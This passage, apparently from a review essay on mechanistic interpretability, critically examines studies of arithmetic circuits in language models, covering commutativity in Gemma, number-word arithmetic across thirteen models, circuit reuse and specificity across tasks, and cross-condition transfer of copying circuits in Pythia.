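Interpreting any cut-off requires knowing how similar two circuits for the same subtask are. If two samples of four-digit additions gave circuits that correlate at only 0.65, a correlation of 0.6 between two different subtasks would be almost as high as it could be. Such variation is plausible, because Wu and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits vary between samples from one pool of prompts. Sun doesn't report a same-subtask baseline for addition. In another experiment, however, Sun splits a set of sports questions into five random parts, compares their circuits, and acknowledges that the differences partly measure sampling variance. Doing the same within each addition subtask would provide the missing baseline.

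The subtasks can form one family at a threshold of 0.4 even if some pairs correlate below 0.4, because Sun's diagram groups subtasks through chains of equivalent pairs. For example, if A and B correlate at 0.65 and so do B and C, then A and C are in the same family even if they correlate at only 0.3.

The number of families has also changed with the method. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024), compared only the effects of attention heads in the same model. It described three groups of problems: those with numbers of equal length, those in which one number has a single digit, and all others. Sun, Sun and Shepard had proposed these groups after looking at the model's accuracy, so the differences they then found between the groups' circuits were not a prediction of accuracy. The later paper improves on this by deriving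 its families from the circuits.

### Swapping the two numbers

Sun measured accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask. Gemma generally did better when the first number was longer, and for some pairs of lengths, swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun argues that a model that had learned that a + b equals b + a could swap the numbers before adding, so both orders should have the same accuracy and equivalent circuits. Sun found neither and concludes that Gemma does not respect commutativity.

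The accuracy gap shows that the model's answers aren't commutative. If the model solves 70% of problems in one order and 50% in the other, it must get at least 20% of the pairs right in one order and wrong in the other. With 1,000 problems in each order, a gap of that size can't be due to chance. A more direct test would present each pair in both orders and compare the answers, which would also detect pairs that get two different wrong answers.

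The difference between the circuits adds little to this. A model that swapped the numbers before adding would need extra components for one of the two orders, so its circuits would differ because it used the rule. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the solved examples also had the same digit lengths as the problem that followed, so swapping the lengths moved the plus sign in every line. Heads that find digits by their position could then receive different scores even if later layers added the numbers in the same way.

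Sun acknowledges that different circuits can implement the same procedure, but considers it a strength that the framework counts them as different. A model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe, and learning theory gives weaker guarantees of generalization for models with longer descriptions. This is a reason to prefer a model with one mechanism, but it is not evidence that Gemma uses two different procedures for 8-digit plus 2-digit and 2-digit plus 8-digit additions.

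Researchers can also test commutativity through behaviour alone. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) trained models on examples of the rule and tested them on new examples. With enough training examples, test accuracy exceeded 99% for both the plus sign and the symbol ⊕. This shows that such models can learn the rule, but it doesn't show that Gemma has learned it.

Sun's other evidence concerns problems within one family, where accuracy falls smoothly as the numbers get longer. If the model solves long problems by repeating a one-digit step that is right about 95% of the time, errors should compound. Sun therefore fits the curve

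accuracy = b − c × 0.95^(a × number of digits)

and gets an R² above 0.99 for numbers of equal length and for a one-digit second number. Each fit, however, has three adjustable values (a, b and c) and only eight subtasks, so almost any smooth decline would fit closely.

A difference between the circuits for two subtasks predicts failure only after the researcher has decided that both call for the same procedure. In an experiment on logical expressions, the small language model phi-1.5 used different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses. When the expressions contained only "not", adding parentheses lowered accuracy by 40%. When they also contained "and", accuracy stayed about the same. Sun regards both results as support for the theory, because parentheses can change an expression's value only in the second case. Sun therefore expects a good model to process the two forms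 differently in that case.

### Numerals and number words in thirteen models

De Varda and colleagues tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions, changing only how each problem was written. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits and appeared in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For example, "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

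The models often get the word versions wrong, so De Varda and colleagues base attribution on the models' own answers. Suppose a model answers 58 to the Italian version of 44 + 22 and 30 to the Italian version of 44 − 22. The researchers look for the units that make 58 more likely than 30. Scores based on the correct answers would instead identify units that make 66 more likely than 22, although the model gives neither answer. The researchers drop problems for which the model gives the same answer to the addition and the subtraction, because there is no difference to explain.

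For each model and format, the circuit is the 1% of MLP neurons at the last token with the highest average scores. The overlaps with the numeric circuit are averages over the models:

| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with numeric circuit | Equivalent share of neurons in common | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
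| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons have an expected overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit overlaps with the numeric one about 14 times as much as expected by chance. Depth doesn't explain this, because the chance level would be only about 0.02 even if all the selected neurons came from the same quarter of the layers. The overlaps are still modest in absolute terms, and at least three quarters of each word circuit lies outside the numeric one.

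The three languages ranked in the same order in every model, both by overlap and (apart from possible ties) by accuracy. But three languages are only three points of comparison, and other properties, such as the amount of training text in each language, could produce the same order. The sizes of the differences also match less well than the order does. Spanish and Italian have nearly the same overlap, but median accuracy in Spanish is more than twice as high.

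The correlations across models have wide margins of error because there are only 13 models. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.34 to 0.92 for English, 0.04 to 0.86 for Spanish and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian. The models also aren't fully independent, since four are versions of Qwen-3 and three belong to the Llama 3 series. Nor do the correlations adjust for model size or general ability. A larger or better-trained model may be more accurate in English and also have more similar circuits across formats, without one causing the other.

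Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, provide an independent comparison of numerals with English number words. They found circuits of edges with EAP-IG in five models, using three-number problems that include multiplication. They then tested how well each circuit, with everything outside it corrupted, preserved the model's preference for the right answer:

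| Model | Accuracy, numerals | Accuracy, words | Faithfulness of numeric circuit on words | Faithfulness of word circuit on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 85.2% | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.8% | 77.2% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 60.0% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6% | 41.2% | 0.36 | 0.31 |

In every model, the numeric circuit handled number words nearly as well as the circuit found on number words, or better. Yet the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 37 percentage points when numbers were written as words. Qwen3-4B lost 32 points although its numeric circuit transferred almost perfectly. A circuit can therefore transfer to a new format even when the model becomes less accurate.

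This is compatible with the result of de Varda and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Kisako and colleagues score only the first token of the answer and compare the right answer with one alternative. A circuit can keep the right answer above that alternative even when the model ranks a third answer highest. Kisako and colleagues also warn against reading low overlap as evidence of separate mechanisms, since a few shared edges may account for much of the computation. An overlap of 0.145 could therefore understate how much English and numeric arithmetic have in common.

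### Predicting individual problems

Comparing problems within one model removes the effect of differences in general quality between models. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues add up the attribution scores of the neurons in that model's numeric circuit and call the sum the problem's loading on the circuit. A loading of 0.4 roughly means that the circuit accounts for 40% of the model's preference for one answer over the other.

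Problems that the models solved had higher loadings than those they got wrong, in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation between loading and correctness was positive and significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance in correctness, so loading leaves most of it unexplained.

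The relationship is also asymmetric. When loading is low, accuracy is close to zero. As loading rises, accuracy rises, but so does the uncertainty about whether the model will be right. De Varda and colleagues measure this uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of a correct answer. If p is 0.02, the entropy is about 0.14 bits, and a prediction of failure is nearly always right. If p is 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. A low loading is therefore a better sign of failure than a high loading is of success.

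This is partly because loading measures how strongly the circuit supports the model's answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. If a model misreads "forty-four" as 34, the circuit may add 34 and 22 and strongly support the answer 56. Huang and colleagues found a related pattern in other tasks. Some representations, especially in earlier layers, strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them even when it goes on to answer incorrectly.

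Some of the asymmetry may come from the low accuracy in these formats. Median accuracy in Italian was 6.8%, so predicting failure on every problem would be right about 93% of the time, while success would be much harder to predict. De Varda and colleagues also drew samples for Llama-3.1-8B in which 80% of the answers in each format were correct. Loading on the numeric circuit still correlated with correctness, at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. So the predictive relationship doesn't depend on low accuracy, but these correlations don't show whether the asymmetry remains when accuracy is higher.

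### Comparison with probes and output entropy

A new predictor is more useful if it adds information that simpler ones lack. For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other predictors of correctness. Two were probes trained to predict correctness, one from the residual stream and one from the MLP neurons. The other two were measures of the model's confidence, the average log-probability of its answer and the entropy of its next-token prediction just before it answers. They entered all five predictors into one regression and divided the explained variance among them. Loading accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness in English, 5.3% in Spanish and 6.0% in Italian, while entropy accounted for 11.9%, 20.4% and 11.1%, respectively.

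Loading contributed significantly in all three languages even with the other predictors in the model, so it isn't just another measure of confidence. But if the only aim is to predict errors, output entropy is the better single measure here, because it explained slightly more than loading in English and far more in the other two languages, and it is much easier to compute.

Loading matched or beat both probes. But the probes were at a disadvantage because they were trained on 2,000 problems written in numerals and had to predict correctness on problems written in words. On numerals, they ranked a problem the model solved above one it got wrong 92% to 93% of the time. A probe trained on English problems might beat loading in English, but it would need English problems with known answers, which loading does not need.

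Experiments by Huang and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest why measures based on causal parts of a model can transfer better. One of their tasks asks whether a price lies between two bounds. They located the part of the model's state that carries an intermediate result, copied it from a new prompt into prompts that the model answers correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as expected. In the original format, this method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 96% for a probe at the last token. When they changed the currency format, the causal method scored 86%, while the probe fell to 63%. The causal method did best in eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

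Most of those tasks involve no arithmetic, and the method requires a hypothesis about the algorithm before the search begins. Unlike loading, it can test whether a particular intermediate result has its expected effect. De Varda and colleagues' measure requires no hypothesis, but it does not distinguish a circuit that calculates a result from one that only passes it along.

### The patching check and the difficulty of the problems

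Attribution scores are approximations, so the link between loading and correctness could be an artifact of the approximation. De Varda and colleagues tested this in all 13 models by activation patching. They copied the numeric circuit's activations from the original prompt into the sign-flipped one and measured how much of the original preference returned. More of it returned on problems the model solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 model-language combinations and significant in 32. It was much larger than for random neurons from the same layers.

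The check shows that the circuit has more influence on the answers to solved problems. De Varda and colleagues also say the circuit drives accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it changes the model's preference between two of its own answers, not whether the model is right. To test whether the circuit drives accuracy, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken its contribution on new problems and see whether accuracy rises or falls.

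Problem difficulty could produce both the patching result and the original correlation. Suppose a set has 100 easy problems, all with a loading of 0.5, and 100 hard ones, all with a loading of 0.2. If the model solves 60 of the easy problems and 10 of the hard ones, the average loading is 0.46 for solved problems and 0.29 for failed ones, even though loading doesn't predict which problems within either group the model will solve. The 2,000 problems also vary in difficulty, since some have three terms instead of two, three digits instead of two, or a carry. Output entropy probably captures part of this difficulty, but the regression doesn't include these features. Repeating the analysis among problems with the same number of terms, digits and carries would be a simple control.

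Two further experiments on Llama-3.1-8B give mixed evidence. In the first, de Varda and colleagues built the numeric circuit only from problems that the model got wrong. Loading on that circuit barely predicted correct answers to problems written in words, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. If loading reflected only how hard a problem is, one might expect this circuit to predict correctness as well as the one built from correct answers. But it was built from 400 problems rather than 1,600, so it was also a noisier estimate. A circuit built from 400 correct answers would be a fairer comparison.

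In the second experiment, De Varda and colleagues took the circuit from each of the four formats in turn. Every circuit predicted correctness in every format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. They would expect this result if all formats draw on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees, but the same pattern would appear if some problems are harder in every format. Circuits from number words predicted correctness in other languages at least as well as the numeric circuit did. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the relationship exists or when it should fail, so a high loading in a new format or on a new kind of problem does not yet justify confidence in the answer.

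## Whether a consistent circuit is specific to mathematics

A circuit that recurs on arithmetic prompts may consist of components that every task requires, so researchers compare it with circuits for other tasks in the same model. In early comparisons, researchers took shared components as a sign that a model reuses one algorithm for several tasks. Li and Subramani later found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlap even for tasks as different as addition and answering science questions. This finding weakens the case for a shared algorithm, although part of the overlap they measured comes from how the scoring methods select components.

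### Shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm

Critics of early circuit research objected that each circuit explained only its own task. If a model handled every task differently, a full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) responded in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by comparing how GPT-2 Medium handles indirect object identification (IOI) and a task called Colored Objects. Colored Objects lists items such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

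Path patching found 25 attention heads in both circuits, four only in the IOI circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit. The Jaccard index is therefore 25/32, or 0.78. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word to the output. The circuits differ in how the first group influences the second. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects a different set of heads directs them toward the right item.

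Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads work the same way in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one in IOI but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active on the colour prompts too, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone.

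They argue that such overlap isn't trivial, because in GPT-2 small the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. But they patched only the paths between heads, so their circuits could not include MLP blocks. If most tasks share MLP blocks, this method would not detect that overlap.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. Li and Subramani report that Lan, Torr and Barez found in 2024 that related sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that these studies don't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with unrelated tasks.

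Tasks can also share components because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected the answers to prompts in natural language. But it cautions that the heads might process the answer rather than the evidence for it, because both tasks ended in yes or no. Arithmetic prompts have the same problem, since nearly all of them ask for a number.

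### Consensus circuits, Reuse@P and the specificity gap

Li and Subramani compared six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard. The latest version of their paper uses five models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task and model, they proceeded as follows:

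1. Score every unit on each prompt and keep the top K%, which gives one circuit per prompt.
2. Collect the units that appear in at least a share P of these circuits. This is the task's consensus circuit.
3. For each prompt, calculate the share of its circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit. The average of these shares is Reuse@P.

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. With P = 100%, the consensus circuit is {A, B} and Reuse@P is 50%. With P = 50%, unit C also qualifies because it appears in two of the three circuits, and Reuse@P rises to 67%. The main results use K = 10% and P = 50%. If the circuits were random, each unit would appear in about 10% of them and almost none would reach the 50% threshold, so Reuse@P would be close to zero.

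Li and Subramani call the matched random set in their necessity score a capacity-matched control. To measure specificity, they compare the damage from different circuits to the same task:

specificity gap for task A = (drop in A's accuracy without A's circuit) − (mean drop in A's accuracy without another task's circuit)

If removing addition's own circuit lowers performance on addition by 90 percentage points, and removing each of the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 60, addition's specificity gap is 30 points. A gap near zero means that the other tasks' circuits matter, on average, about as much to addition as its own.

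They scored the units with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply activation differences by gradients, but RelP calculates the gradients differently so that the scores come closer to the effects of actual patching.

| Units and scoring method | Median Reuse@P | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
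| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to mathematics, and the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. The RelP gap of 5.4 points for components comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is 13 and 14 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

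The RelP results also show that components can recur consistently without being much more causally important than others. The same heads and MLP blocks make up most of the circuit across prompts, but removing them reduces the model's performance only slightly more than removing a random set.

The scoring method affected the component circuits more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. A researcher may therefore find the same components on every sum because the scoring method tends to select them.

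Whether a circuit appears necessary also depends on the method used to find it. In the first version of the paper, which used plain attribution patching, removing the object-colour circuit from OLMo-2-1B did far more damage than removing a random set. In the latest version, which uses EAP-IG, removing a random set does as much damage as removing the circuit when K is 10%.

In OLMo-2-1B, components also recurred before the model had learned the task. With P at 95%, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. For most of the remaining main phase, it was between 7% and 19% for addition. The model could hardly add at any point in this phase, and its accuracy rose from 2% to 37% only after a final phase of training on curated text. High consistency early in training therefore can't have reflected a working method of addition.

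### Why the component circuits overlap

Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks perform general functions, such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six consensus circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. But much of this overlap can result from the number of MLP blocks in the circuits.

Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit consists of 24 of them and no heads. The circuits of the other tasks contain about 21 MLP blocks and one or two heads on average. Two random selections of 24 and 21 blocks would share

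24 × 21 / 26 ≈ 19

blocks. The addition circuit shares an average of 20 components with another task's circuit, so the overlap is about what a type-matched baseline predicts. In this model, the overlap shows mainly that EAP-IG selects nearly every MLP block, whatever the task.

Two circuits in Llama-3.2-3B overlap more than this baseline predicts. The addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks and 29 of the 672 heads, while another task's circuit contains about 18 MLP blocks and 40 heads. The two circuits share 26 components. About 18 of these are MLP blocks, because the addition circuit contains every block, so about eight are heads, compared with two expected by chance. Some heads therefore do appear to serve several tasks.

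Of the three heads that all six tasks share in this model, one sends 76% of its attention from the last token to the marker that opens the text, much like the heads that other researchers found in Llama-3-8B. Another, in layer 15, mostly attends to the part of the prompt that matters for the task. It sends 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the names in IOI sentences and 47% to the truth values and variables in logical expressions. A researcher who looked only at arithmetic prompts could easily have called it a head for fetching operands.

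The capacity-matched control does not work for a circuit that contains every MLP block, as Llama's addition circuit does. A random set drawn from outside that circuit has no MLP blocks, and a random set with 28 MLP blocks has the same 28 as the circuit. High necessity for this circuit may therefore reflect only the general importance of MLP blocks.

Large ablations also make the specificity gap hard to interpret. If removing any of the six circuits reduces addition from 100% to 0%, the gap is zero, even if the circuits have little in common. This may explain why the specificity gap for EAP-IG neuron circuits falls from 29.4 to 18.1 points when K rises from 10% to 30%, and why the component circuit for addition is specific in most models when K is 1% but not when it is 5% or above.

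In the two Gemma models, this smallest addition circuit has only two MLP blocks and lies mostly in the last few layers, whereas the smallest circuits for other tasks tend to lie earlier. This broadly matches the late MLP blocks that Stolfo and colleagues identified by patching. Component circuits can therefore be specific to addition if they are small enough, but those that contain 5% or more of the model's components lack this specificity.

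Li and Subramani also consider whether a lack of specificity is a defect. Training might favour operations that a model can use for many tasks, such as retrieving a relevant item from the prompt, and this reuse might help it generalize. If so, the shared core is worth studying in its own right. The argument is plausible, and the head in layer 15 is the kind of component we would expect if it were right. But then a circuit that recurs across mathematical prompts may not be evidence of a mathematical mechanism, because a component that retrieves digits, names and truth values may contribute to a model's mathematical ability without being specific to mathematics.

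### Neurons and learned features

Neuron circuits are more specific partly because two tasks can use the same MLP block without using the same neurons in it. Except for the two sets of science questions, the Jaccard index between neuron circuits for different tasks was at most 0.19. At the neuron level, the two scoring methods also agreed more on addition than on any other task, with overlaps of 0.32 to 0.43 between their circuits.

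The circuits for different addition prompts share few neurons, which makes it harder to speak of one circuit for addition. With EAP-IG in Gemma-2-2B, only about 4% of the neurons in the circuit for a typical addition prompt belong to the consensus circuit, possibly because different sums use different neurons.

Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few active features from a large dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with average gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the intact model's accuracy. Average reuse was only slightly higher for feature circuits, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%.

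The averages obscure a large difference for addition, where reuse rose from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. Removing addition's consensus features eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition, while removing another task's consensus features eliminated roughly 30% of it. No other task combined this much reuse with such a large gap. Li and Subramani conclude that features are subject to the same trade-off as neurons, but this seems less true for arithmetic than for the other tasks. However, this evidence comes from one model, and the autoencoders missed 6% to 53% of the variation in its activations, depending on the layer.

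The IOI results suggest caution about shared features. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's highest-scoring features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A researcher who kept only the consistent features would have discarded the ones that select the name.

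The addition features do affect the answer, so they can't be irrelevant in the same way. But they might represent the numbers rather than the calculation. Addition is the only one of the six tasks in which every prompt is an operation on numbers written as digits. Neurons or features that detect digits, or that make the model output a number, would contribute to addition but little to choosing a name. They would look specific to addition in this comparison even if the model also used them to copy a telephone number.

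Changing the type of ablation doesn't settle the question. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages over addition prompts, the specificity gap for addition neurons grew in three of the five models. Averages within one template keep any constant response to its wording, so the damage must come from losing information about the particular numbers. That loss would do damage whether a neuron uses the information to add or only passes it on. Stolfo and colleagues address this question more directly by comparing arithmetic with number retrieval.

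### Components exclusive to addition

Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific components within the overlapping circuits. They split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task, then removed each set separately. For this experiment they set P = 100%, so a consensus circuit included only components that recurred on all prompts of its task.

Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Addition was also the only task for which removing the shared core did not do the most damage.

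This is the best evidence in the study that some heads or MLP blocks matter particularly for arithmetic. But it compares damage to different tasks, unlike the specificity gap, which compares damage to a single task. Addition could simply be easier to disrupt. The percentages in the second row of this table are invented to show how that would look:

| Removed components | Accuracy lost on addition | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
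|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to addition (measured) | 95% | 25% |
| Exclusive to another task (invented) | 90% | 25% |

If the result in the second row were real, removing almost any group of components would ruin addition, and the first row would be weak evidence about arithmetic. A value of 10% instead of 90% would show that addition depends specifically on its own components. The results for the other tasks don't settle whether it does, because they average the damage over all the tasks that the removed components don't belong to.

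Guessing may also widen the difference. A damaged model that guesses will almost never produce the right sum, but it can choose the right one of four letters a quarter of the time, or the right truth value half the time. Llama-3.2-3B answers 72% of the logical expressions correctly when intact, so it would lose only 31% of its original accuracy if it fell to the 50% expected from guessing.

Another possible explanation is that addition needs more of the model than the other tasks do, rather than blocks devoted to arithmetic. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% of components includes all 28 MLP blocks on almost every addition prompt, but an average of 17 to 22 on prompts from the other tasks. In Qwen3-4B, it includes an average of 35 of the 36 blocks on addition prompts. Many of the components exclusive to addition are therefore probably MLP blocks that other tasks use less regularly. Removing the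 same number of randomly chosen MLP blocks from the rest of the addition circuit would test this explanation.

Even a convincing result would apply only to addition. The study includes no subtraction, multiplication or word problems, so it cannot show whether these components help with other calculations.

### What the same units do in ordinary text

Comparing tasks shows which circuits matter for which prompts. Researchers can also check when a unit that seems to have a mathematical role is active in ordinary text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows why one dataset is not enough for this. BERT is an early language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences that activated it most.

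Three datasets each suggested a clear meaning for neuron 221, but the meanings were unrelated. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were about what songs mean. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. Across four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often (82%), so finding a pattern is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent a concept.

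They trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of the model's activation space. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other.

A set of arithmetic prompts is much narrower than a collection of Quora questions. If the prompts differ only in their numbers, any pattern in a neuron's activations must relate to those numbers, whatever the neuron does elsewhere. A neuron that fires when a sum is between 60 and 70 could have an unrelated role in a news article. The BERT results rely on activations alone and come mainly from the model's final layer, so they don't undermine patching experiments that show a neuron affecting the model's answer to a sum. But they are a reason not to infer the neuron's general role from sums alone.

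A unit that is active in ordinary text may still be doing arithmetic there. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, has a learned feature that is active on "calc: 36+59=" and responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers who searched other texts for this feature found it in contexts where no sum appeared:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that this one would end at minute 45.
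- In a table of business figures, the costs rose by the same amount in each row, so the model could add that amount to the last cost to predict the next.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, and 1959 + 36 = 1995.

In the citation, replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model used the feature to work out the last digit of the year. A researcher who classified the citation as non-mathematical text would have concluded that the feature isn't specific to addition.

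The examples don't show how specific the feature is overall. The researchers selected them from texts in which the feature was active, and often, but not always, found a reason to expect a sum ending in 5. Estimating specificity would require taking a random sample of those texts and counting how many involve addition.

### Control prompts

The experiments with ordinary text suggest that "mathematical" and "non-mathematical" are too broad as categories. An arithmetic prompt contains digits, requires a calculation, follows a particular layout and ends in a number, and a recurring unit could serve any of these. Separate controls can distinguish them. The entries below show whether four hypothetical units should matter for the answer:

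| Prompt | Unit that reads digits | Unit that adds | Unit that depends on the layout | Unit that favours number words and digits in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "44 + 22 =" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Anna is in room 44 and Ben is in room 22. Anna's room is number" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Three days after Monday comes" | No | Yes | No | No |
| "red + blue =" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "The number of days in a week is" | No | No | No | Yes |

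The room prompt contains numbers but requires no calculation, while the prompt about Monday requires a calculation but contains no digits. The colour prompt is laid out like a sum but involves no mathematics. The answer to the last prompt is a number, but the model can recall it without calculating. All four hypothetical units would recur on every sum, but each has a different pattern of effects.

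Results from real units will be less clear. A model may work out the day of the week without adding, and a plus sign between two colours may activate some of its arithmetic neurons. Each control therefore needs many prompts in several wordings. The model also has to answer them well, since removing the circuit can't much reduce accuracy that is already close to zero.

Researchers should test specificity in both directions by finding one circuit for addition and another for a control task such as number retrieval, then measuring performance on both tasks after removing each circuit. They should use the same method to find both circuits and include the same number of units in each. If removing the addition circuit mainly harms addition and removing the retrieval circuit mainly harms retrieval, the results can't be due to one task being easier to disrupt. The ablations also have to be small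 enough that the model can still do some unrelated task. Otherwise, the model might fail at both tasks whichever circuit is removed.

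## Different circuits that perform the same computation

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model handles two kinds of prompt differently because the circuits found for them share few edges. Sun, for example, took differences between circuits as a sign that Gemma adds differently depending on the length of the numbers. But a model may contain several circuits that do the same job, and a discovery method may return different ones for different sets of prompts. To rule this out, researchers need to run each circuit on the other circuit's prompts, a check known as cross-condition transfer. According to Makou and colleagues, Sun did not test whether the differences in structure led to differences in function.

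### Circuits for common and rare words

Makou and colleagues ran such a test on a large scale, but with token copying rather than mathematics. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the sixth word. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare, so the task itself does not require a different mechanism for each.

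They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of the Pythia models. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. All the words are lowercase, and the bands have the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition draws words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. With five conditions, three independent samples of prompts per condition and five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they produced 75 circuits.

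The discovery method, ACDC, goes through a model's edges and removes each one whose loss changes the predictions by less than a set amount. Makou and colleagues then compared the circuits' edges and tested every circuit on every band:

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
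| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band share only about 56% of their edges, so the roughly 54% shared by equal-sized circuits from different bands only looks like specialization. The gap between bands is statistically reliable in every model but tiny compared with the variation within one band. The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization.

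The averages don't show an asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two rarer bands correctly answered 92.1% of the prompts with common words, while circuits from the two more common bands correctly answered only 71.7% of the prompts with rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words, which contain most of the edges in the others. That is plausible, but it also means some of the smaller circuits lack edges that help with rare words, so the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable.

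In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. The main result, that circuits transfer well between bands, still held. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

### The edges that most circuits share

Edges that occur in all five conditions recover only part of a circuit's accuracy, from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that occur in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70 million parameters.

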